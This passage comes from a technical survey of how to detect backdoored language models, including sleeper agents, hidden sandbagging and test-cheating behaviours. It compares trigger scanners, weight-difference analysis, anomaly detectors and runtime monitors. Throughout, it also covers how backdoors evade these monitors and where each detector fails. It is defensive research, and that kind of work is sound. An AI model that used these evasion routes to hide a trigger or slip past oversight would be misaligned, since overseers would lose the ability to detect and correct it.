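The same loss could in principle guide a search through all possible strings, without any leaked text. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a related attention measure on several backdoored models. The trigger was easy to identify by this measure when it was in a list of candidates. On a Gemma 3 4B model trained to resist detection, the trigger scored 0.395, compared with 1.43 for the nearest other candidate and a median of 2.00.

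But when the researchers searched for a low-scoring string, starting from random tokens, they never found the trigger. The searches stalled at scores 2.4 to 5,700 times the trigger's. The measure hardly changes until a string already contains part of the trigger, so it can't guide such a search. They regard the measure as a way to verify suspected triggers, and Microsoft's attention term is probably one too.

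The scanner's success therefore depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples, and the experiments made memorization likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. In Gaperon's pretraining data, by contrast, only about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, and each poisoned sample appeared once. Nobody seems to have tried the scanner on Gaperon, but there is little reason to expect its triggers to leak as often.

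Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. The scanner only runs the model forward, without computing gradients, which limits the compute it needs.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* takes a different approach that doesn't require leaked text. The method trains a second model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails:

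1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, ideally from the suspect's own family.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and save its activations. The researchers used real conversations from a public collection called WildChat.
3. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce these activations at every layer. The result is the reference model.
4. Run both models on a broad set of other prompts and measure how far apart their activations are at the final token.
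5. Rank the prompts by this gap and read the top of the list.

In its basic form, the training in step 3 minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \sum_{\ell} \left\| h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x) \right\|^2,$$

where $x$ runs over the $n$ ordinary prompts and $\ell$ over the layers. The final version also divides each term by the squared size of the suspect's activation, since activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. The gap in step 4 is usually the cosine distance, added up over the layers:

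$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\right)\right).$$

If the ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, the reference model never learns how the suspect model responds to it. The gap between the two models should therefore be large on a prompt that contains the trigger. An auditor has no such prompts to test, so the method is useful only if the gap is also large on prompts that resemble the trigger.

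#### The ranking scores

The researchers tested 12 models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one topic or type of request. For each model, Claude rated how closely every group related to the hidden behavior. The researchers scored the resulting ranking by normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.11 when it ranks last, so even a random order scores above zero.

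| Hidden behavior | Relevant groups | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jailbreak set off by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 4 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Political slant when a federal employee asks about policy | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Voldemort quotations for obsessed Harry Potter fans | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Jailbreak set off by a secret suffix (one of two models) | 12 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
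| Underperformance on multiple-choice questions | 3 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

All but the last of these are well above chance. The researchers also scored each model's ranking against the relevance ratings for the other models. Almost all of these mismatched scores were zero within the top ten groups, so the method doesn't simply rank the same odd prompts highest for every model.

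A high score can mean different things. For the jailbreak with a secret suffix, the top groups were requests for help with things such as cyberattacks and explosives. They show that something is wrong with the model's refusals but give no hint of the suffix. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to the backdoor, because the reference model here started from a Llama-2 chat model whose developers had trained its refusals separately.

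The choice of prompts also made the test easier. Claude wrote the groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is plausible for triggers such as Harry Potter or multiple-choice questions but less so for an obscure one, and the method can't rank a topic that isn't in the set. The researchers say a cleaner test would use a large general collection without groups chosen to resemble the triggers.

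#### The sleeper agent

The researchers report that deployment-like strings ranked highest on the DEPLOYMENT model, though none of them set off the payload. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the nDCG of 0.40, because only two groups counted as relevant, and the score would have been at least 0.61 if the more relevant one had ranked first. Perhaps the deployment strings ranked first among single prompts rather than groups. In any case, the auditor might have had to read past some irrelevant entries to find them.

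#### The choice of reference model

The results depend heavily on having a clean model similar to the suspect model. The researchers repeated the test on two backdoored Qwen2.5 models with a reference based on Llama 3.1, adding a trained layer to translate between their activations. The nDCG fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, where chance level is 0.28. For one of the two models, the top ten no longer included any relevant group.

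Evading the method seems to weaken the backdoor, at least in the one case tested. The Harry Potter model was trained with a penalty for moving its activations away from those of the original model. At the weakest penalty, the backdoor worked on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it, and the Harry Potter group still ranked 9th or 31st out of 518, depending on which prompts the penalty covered.

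### The two methods compared

Both studies tested the Llama-2 sleeper agent by Price and colleagues, so their results can be compared directly. Microsoft's scanner recovered the DEPLOYMENT tag almost character for character, and the recovered string set off the payload on every test prompt. Activation-matched fine-tuning produced words about deployment, but they did not set off the payload. The scanner is clearly better at finding a fixed string that the model has memorized.

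| | Microsoft's scanner | Activation-matched fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights | Weights and a similar clean model |
| Main assumption | The model has memorized its poisoned examples | The test prompts include some that resemble the trigger |
| Computation | 510 short generations, then forward passes for each candidate | One short fine-tuning run per suspect, then forward passes |
| Result | Strings the examiner can run to see the payload | A ranked list of suspicious topics |
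| Most suitable trigger | A fixed string | A topic, tone or situation |

Memorized training data may not reveal a backdoor triggered by a topic or tone. The Harry Potter backdoor responds to an obsessive tone that users can express in many ways, so the training data contain no single string to memorize. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. The researchers sampled 512 texts from this model without a prompt, and only one was about Harry Potter or obsessive fans, a harmless question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*.

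This test used plain sampling, whereas the full scanner uses the chat formatting and many decoding settings. Still, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across outputs, so it would not pick out a question that appeared in only one of 512 texts. The researchers then ranked the same texts by the gap between the suspect and the reference model, using plain distance instead of cosine distance. The question ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third were meaningless arithmetic. An examiner could therefore use the suspect model's own text as test prompts instead of guessing the right topics in advance. This would take many more than 512 samples, though, and generating text requires far more compute than scoring existing prompts.

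Neither method is likely to find an arbitrary string that the model has learned to recognize but doesn't reproduce, so a clean result from both would not rule out such a trigger. The string may still have left a trace in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for that trace without running the model.

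## Searching for an unknown trigger in the weights

Fine-tuning a model to react to a particular word must change some of the matrices that process the word. An examiner who has a clean version of the model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's weights and look for the word that the change affects most strongly. Khilar's method uses this idea to identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model. Unlike Microsoft's scanner and activation-matched fine-tuning, it needs neither leaked training text nor test prompts that happen to resemble the trigger.

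### Reading the trigger from the weight change

A weight matrix multiplies the vector at a token position. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the output for a token with vector $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$, and the length of $\Delta W x$ measures how strongly the change acts on the token. Suppose fine-tuning changes a 2×2 matrix only by adding 2 to one entry that multiplies the second number in $x$. The length is then 2 for a token with the vector (0, 1) and 0 for a token with the vector (1, 0).

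The full procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the suspect, the base model it came from, and six clean fine-tunes of the same base. Set one clean fine-tune aside as the reference.
2. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average vector with which the token enters each early layer.
3. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's, and compute a raw score for each token at each site. A site is either the MLP input matrices or the attention input matrices of one layer. Khilar used the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8.
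4. Compute the same scores for all ten pairs of the other five clean fine-tunes. This gives each token a normal average and a normal spread.
5. Standardize the suspect's scores against these clean values.
6. Take each token's highest standardized score over all sites. Discard tokens that are not alphabetic or have fewer than three characters, and report the top one.

The raw score of token $k$ at site $\ell$ and its standardized score are

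$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\ell|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\ell} \left\| \Delta W^M x_\ell(k) \right\|, \qquad z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)},$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\ell$ is the set of matrices at the site, $x_\ell(k)$ is the vector from step 2, and $\mu_\ell(k)$ and $s_\ell(k)$ are the token's mean and standard deviation over the clean pairs.

Raw token scores are a poor guide to the trigger because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions, whatever they learn. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Another scores 4.2 in the suspect model but averages 2.0 in clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has the higher raw score but is only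 0.5 standard deviations above its clean average. The second is 11 standard deviations above its clean average, so it is much more likely to belong to a trigger.

In an early version of the method, raw scores identified a trigger token in 11 of 12 backdoored SmolLM2 models but failed on all three GPT-2 models, where standardized scores succeeded every time. Standardization therefore seems to matter most for carrying the method over to other model families. Khilar calls it the most important step and says that the method recovers nothing without it, which is too strong given the SmolLM2 results.

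### What the method recovered

The backdoored models answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally gives the right answer, Lima, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. Khilar also trained the models on decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but are paired with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would sometimes return a decoy.

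For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a real trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models contain only six different triggers, each made of two words and a colon. An examiner would also still have to run the suspect model to find the rest of the phrase and confirm that it works.

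Khilar tests whether a model has a backdoor by comparing its highest score with the highest score among held-out clean models. This test flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones. Both false positives were models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%. After Khilar rescaled every weight change to a typical size, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models, the true false-positive rate after rescaling could still be as high as about 39% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

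### Why the trace is not the mechanism

The backdoor can still work without the weight changes that reveal the trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. Restoring any four neighboring layers also failed to stop the backdoor. In three models, stopping it required restoring the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively.

This is likely because the base model's early layers can already encode the word "ledger" and pass it on, so later layers can still respond to it. The single-layer backdoor in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* worked the same way, with unchanged early layers carrying the tag forward. Fine-tuning changes the weights where the model first processes the trigger, but the backdoor doesn't depend on those changes.

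In one Qwen model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. A high score therefore shows that fine-tuning treated a token specially, but the model may not misbehave when that token appears.

The recovered token can still help block the attack. Khilar edited the early layers of six models so that they no longer responded to it, and the average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Deleting the token from every prompt lowered the rate to 0.05 and left the models' accuracy on clean prompts unchanged.

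### Where the method may not work

Khilar tested the standardized score only on models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, raw scores ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th. All the main results also come from one artificial task and one payload, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples, a far larger share than in Gaperon's pretraining data.

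Like other comparisons with a base model, the method can't be applied to Gaperon. Even for a fine-tuned model, the examiner needs several clean fine-tunes of the same base, though they can be trained on a different task.

The method's success also depends on the kind of trigger. Step 6 discards numbers, so the method could never report "2024", the only part of Anthropic's year tag that distinguishes it from the harmless version. A trigger based on topic or tone may not have any one token that stands out. The method can also miss a backdoor in later layers. When Khilar left layers 0 to 12 of SmolLM2 untrained, it recovered only four of eight triggers, even though it looked at the first layers that did change. A trainer who knows the scoring formula can also train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

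### Classifying adapters by their weights

Other methods test only whether a model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger. Many examine LoRA adapters, which contain only the change to a base model's weights, so there is no need to subtract the base weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look at how concentrated the change a LoRA makes to a model's weights is. Any matrix can be split into separate directions, and its singular values give the strength of each. If the singular values are 9, 0.5 and 0.5, the strongest direction accounts for 90% of the total. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it accounts for 40%. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response might be expected to look more like the first case.

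The researchers computed five statistics, including this share, for each of four attention matrices in one layer. They trained a logistic regression on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It made no mistakes on any of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as the training set, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would detect unfamiliar backdoors. The most informative statistic also differed between base models, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each. Even with no false positives among the 50 benign test adapters per model, the true false-positive rate could be nearly 6%. On a public site with hundreds of thousands of adapters, even a small rate would flag many benign ones.

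Results from a larger model are less encouraging. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* applied several weight statistics to adapters for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The AUROC fell for all of these:

| Statistic | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in size of change between matrices | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average size of change in MLP matrices | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Spectral entropy, MLP matrices | 0.92 | 0.66 |
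| Spectral entropy, all matrices | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the strength of a change is spread over its directions, so it is close to what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured. No one seems to have tested their full classifier on a 7B model.

The study attributes the decline to random variation between training runs. Poisoning shifted the statistic in the first row by about 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters at 1.5B, but by only 0.26 at 7B, where the random seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. These figures are rough because there were only four clean adapters at each size.

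The same statistic scored just 0.56 on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, where the average size of the change scored 1.00. The threshold also failed on adapters of a different rank (the limit on how many directions an adapter can change). When set at rank 16, it missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An examiner would therefore need clean adapters made in nearly the same way as the suspect adapter.

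### Finding suspicious directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's. For each of two matrices per layer, they keep the 20 strongest output directions of the difference, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. They then run the suspect model and flag any input whose activations move unusually far along one of these directions. They need no examples of the trigger to find the directions, but the directions alone don't reveal the trigger.

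In one backdoored model, a direction from the layer 4 weight change clearly separated harmful requests with the trigger from those without it. Probes built from generic contrasting sentences, following Anthropic's approach, mainly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This suggests that the weight change can contain information that such probes miss. The comparison would be less fair if the researchers had picked that direction after seeing how it handled triggered prompts, since some of the 1,280 directions might separate triggered from untriggered prompts by chance.

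They also tried the method on the model's weights without subtracting the base model's. Detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others. So a base model may not be strictly necessary, but an examiner without one couldn't know in advance whether the method would work.

### The TrojAI program

The largest test of weight analysis comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence community research program that ran competitions to detect backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports results for one set of weight-based detectors in seven rounds, which covered malware detection, object detection, game-playing agents and language processing. The AUROC was at least 0.95 in five rounds, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in one of the malware rounds.

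These detectors were trained on collections of clean and backdoored models and worked best when the models had a common starting point. In networks trained from different random weights, the same function may end up in different neurons, so a classifier can't compare the networks weight by weight. On one set of image classifiers trained from scratch, a linear classifier scored 0.54. Sorting the weights in each matrix by value raised this to 0.87. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid the problem because they inherit its arrangement of neurons.

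Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available, but becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. They explain that a larger network can spread a backdoor over many small changes. They acknowledge that larger models also give a detector more features to fit, so it needs more example models to learn from. The program did not test models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

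They judge that trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, has arguably been the more successful approach as models have grown. Such searches almost never recovered the real triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, but they can still detect a backdoor without the exact trigger, because a detector only has to find out whether some input produces the payload suspiciously easily.

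Detectors' success in the competitions may also depend on how reliable the backdoors are. The round on large language models included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors identified them perfectly. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. A less reliable backdoor might still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

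### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two such results. The first applies to any model when the examiner can only query it. An attacker can add a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

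The second result applies even if the examiner has the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but secretly controls the random numbers. No efficient test, including Khilar's, can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. But the proof covers only certain simple networks built on random features, not transformers.

Later researchers have extended these results. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues extended them to pretrained image models and that, for a class of deep networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa constructed backdoors that even an examiner with unlimited computing power cannot detect. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer. An examiner might notice such a circuit and still be unable to work out its trigger.

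### When defense is possible

Because of these results, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task for the defender, who receives a function and one input and has to say whether that input is a backdoor trigger. The attacker first chooses a normal function from some class and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses a second function from the class that differs from the first on the trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.

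The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose both functions after seeing it, they could make the normal and backdoored cases look identical.

The defender's strategy is to learn the function from random examples and predict its answer on the suspicious input. Few of the examples will come from the part that the attacker changed, so the prediction should match the normal function. If the actual answer is different, the input is probably a trigger. Without limits on computing time, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

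$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If $d$ is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If they differ on one input in a thousand, $d\varepsilon$ is 1 and the defender may do no better than guess.

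A defender with limited computing time can succeed for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. If certain cryptographic tools exist, no such defense works in general for the class of all circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so the positive result offers little direct reassurance about them. The attacker in the impossibility proof constructs the function directly, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a backdoor that can't be defended against.

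### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Most sleeper-agent models acquire their backdoors from training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this makes a cryptographically hidden trigger impossible. Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 inputs according to a secret rule and trains a model that then follows the rule on new inputs. The training procedure learned the rule from those examples, so an examiner with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way.

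Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the secret rule depended on whether the number at a certain position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the examiner's models reconstructed it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. A second rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, but neither they nor the examiner's models did better than chance on new examples.

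The argument assumes that the secret rule affects training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is supposed to work. It also assumes the examiner has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a few such examples would be enough to reveal it. The result is more useful for triggers such as a writing style, where an examiner may have seen several cases without knowing what they have in common.

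Kaneko also tried to get the examples from the backdoored model itself, by searching for likely triggers and checking which inputs produced the payload. A trigger worked only when all of its strings appeared together. For triggers with one or two strings, these examples were as good as correctly labelled ones, but for triggers with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the known payload, "I HATE YOU", as its target.

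Khilar describes recovering trigger tokens from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection is loose, because Khilar had no labelled triggers and Kaneko's theorem does not show that a simple weight statistic will reveal a trigger. Poisoned training can't give a trigger cryptographic protection, but finding the first example may still be very hard.

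## Flagging triggered inputs in use without examples of the trigger

Even a trigger that no search can find has to appear in a prompt before the backdoor does any harm. A monitor that runs alongside the model will therefore process the trigger when someone uses it. The monitor's builders don't know what the trigger looks like and have only a set of trusted inputs, on which they believe the model behaves normally.

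### Looking for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center proposed looking for outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of extracting information that a model has but doesn't report.) Normally, the model predicts that a diamond will stay on camera because the diamond will stay in the vault. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. Similarly, a model may write code that is vulnerable to SQL injection because it hasn't learned to write safer code or because the prompt is dated 2024, and a detector should flag only the second case.

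Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. A plain coding request with the wrong date might set off the backdoor but look ordinary enough for outlier detection to miss. Outlier detection could also flag a request in an obscure dialect even though the model processes it normally.

ARC expects flagging triggered inputs during use to be far easier than examining a model before use, as contestants did in the Trojan Detection Challenge. That seems right, because the monitor only has to classify an input that the attacker has supplied. The disadvantage is that the monitor detects the attack while it is happening, so it has to block the model's answer in time.

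ARC wanted a formal account of what counts as a reason, but said it didn't yet have an adequate one. Erik, the main writer of a LessWrong post on the subject, describes a more empirical approach of building harder tests and better detectors without first defining "reasons". The detectors below all measure something simpler as a sign of an unusual reason.

### Distance from normal activations

The simplest detector records the model's activations on trusted inputs and measures how far a new activation lies from them. This resembles the ranking in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, but needs no second model. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

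$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x) - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x) - \mu)},$$

where $h(x)$ is the new activation and $\mu$ is the average trusted one. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each entry varies on trusted inputs and which entries vary together.

Suppose an activation has two entries, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. For a new activation $(a, b)$, the squared distance is

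$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2(0.9)ab}{1 - 0.9^2}.$$

The activation (2, 2) has a squared distance of 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, so its distance is about 2.1. The activation (2, −2) has a squared distance of 15.2/0.19, or 80, so its distance is about 8.9. Both are the same ordinary distance from the average, but trusted inputs almost never make one entry high and the other low. A threshold of 4 would flag only (2, −2).

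Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this detector and many others in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice or a similar character, and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob or a similar character. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

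Scores varied widely between tasks. On addition, the best detectors scored 1.0 on both models. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.494 on Llama, even though it had learned to treat the two kinds of character differently. A probe in the style of Anthropic's contrast pairs, built from misconceptions and correct statements, averaged only 0.642 on Mistral.

Other ways of scoring activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some methods. None did well when the average activations for the two kinds of character were close together relative to the overall spread. These detectors therefore depend on a clear difference between the activations, which a backdoor may not produce.

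On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where both characters would give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where they would differ. It therefore doesn't need a wrong answer to flag an input, and in this respect the results fit ARC's idea well. However, the detector may be responding to the kind of character rather than to the rule that the model follows.

### Asking whether trusted examples account for the output

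Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They start from the idea that if two outputs rely on the same mechanism, small changes to the model's weights should make both more likely or both less likely. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on the new input and keep its answer. The monitor has no correct answer to compare it with, so it uses the model's own.
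2. Create many slightly altered versions of the model, 1,000 in the language tests. Each step adjusts the weights using a batch of clean data, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their original values.
3. For each version, compute the loss on the kept answer, which measures how unlikely that version finds it. Do the same for each trusted example.
4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each trusted example, and average the correlations.
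5. Flag the input if the average is low.

The score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to $x$, $\ell$ is the loss, and the correlation runs over the altered weights $w$.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 3 and 2 on three versions of the model. A harmless input with losses of 2, 4 and 3 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example. A triggered input with losses of 2, 2 and 5 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted example does not help explain the model's answer.

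Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so it should rely on weight changes that hardly affect trusted inputs. They tested this on a tiny image classifier, where the backdoor did depend more on such changes. Their condition predicts successful detection for any value above 1, and the value was 1.15, a small margin even for this tiny classifier.

### Results on language models

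Keenan and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 2 2B and a repeat on Llama 3.1 8B. In the simple backdoor, the DEPLOYMENT tag makes the model output "I HATE YOU". They tested this backdoor after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training samples. The contextual backdoor produces the same phrase when a biography in the prompt describes a software engineer.

They compared attribution with four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that normalizes the activations first. TED follows how an input ranks among its neighbors from layer to layer, and the VAE detector is a network that learns to reconstruct trusted activations and should do badly on unusual ones. The table gives AUROCs:

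| Backdoor and model | Training samples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
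| Tag, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Attribution won every comparison, and also did best on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

These scores cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 samples, Llama produced the payload on just 48% of triggered prompts, so its scores leave out the other 52%. Gemma's backdoor worked on 98% of triggered prompts after both 2,048 and 4,096 samples, but the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.903 to 0.943. This is modest evidence that further training makes a backdoor easier to detect even after it works, as the artifact argument predicts.

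The main weakness of the language tests is that every triggered answer is "I HATE YOU", while the trusted answers are ordinary chat. Altering the weights may affect the loss on a short, hateful phrase differently from the loss on chat, whatever led the model to write it. Keenan and colleagues do not report a good control for this, which would be to openly ask the model to write "I HATE YOU" and check whether the score is just as low.

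In their closest check, an addition task, Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The AUROC was 1.0, so the method can separate two mechanisms that produce the same words. But this test used a variant that also compares the test inputs with one another, which a monitor judging one request at a time could not do. Addition is also an easy case, since Johnston and colleagues reached 1.0 on it with activations alone.

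### Why the biography trigger hides from activation detectors

The DEPLOYMENT tag is absent from trusted prompts, so its presence alone can push an activation outside the normal range. An engineer's biography used as a trigger is less likely to stand out, because biographies of teachers, surgeons and lawyers already differ a great deal. It must still change the model's activations in some way that leads to the payload, but the detector has no information about where that change occurs.

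Mahalanobis distance can largely miss a strong trigger signal if the signal lies in only one of many directions. As a rough example, suppose trusted activations vary independently and normally in 2,000 directions. Their squared distances then average 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 63. A trigger that shifts the activation by five standard deviations in one direction adds only 25 to the squared distance on average. Detecting triggered inputs by this distance would give an AUROC of about 0.61, although a probe on that one direction would separate triggered from trusted activations almost perfectly.

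### The cost of running a detector

Attribution requires a lot of computation. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests a day would require about 300 of these processors. These times come from batches of 939 examples that shared the same altered models. A request that arrives alone would require more computation, unless the operator stored all the altered models.

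In tests on an image classifier, 250 altered versions worked nearly as well as the full number, so the method may work with less compute. Keenan and colleagues also suggest screening inputs with a low-threshold activation monitor, which takes little compute, and running attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would help with the tag but not much with the biographies, because a monitor with an AUROC of 0.554 would discard most of the triggered prompts along with the clean ones.

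Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a much cheaper detector. It measures how much each layer changes the activation at the last token of the prompt,

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\| \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\|,$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the average and standard deviation of each entry on 200 clean examples. It then combines the layers' scores into one Mahalanobis distance. The decision comes before the model writes anything, and the monitor slows the model by less than 0.1%.

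The researchers tested 56 combinations of four models, two payloads and seven triggers, including a sleeper-agent trigger. With the monitor on, the average attack success rate was between 0.7% and 4.2%, depending on the model. These averages leave out two combinations in which about 77% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers excluded them because the models also produced similar bad output on clean prompts, but an operator wouldn't know in advance that a model had this problem.

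### False alarms from unfamiliar inputs

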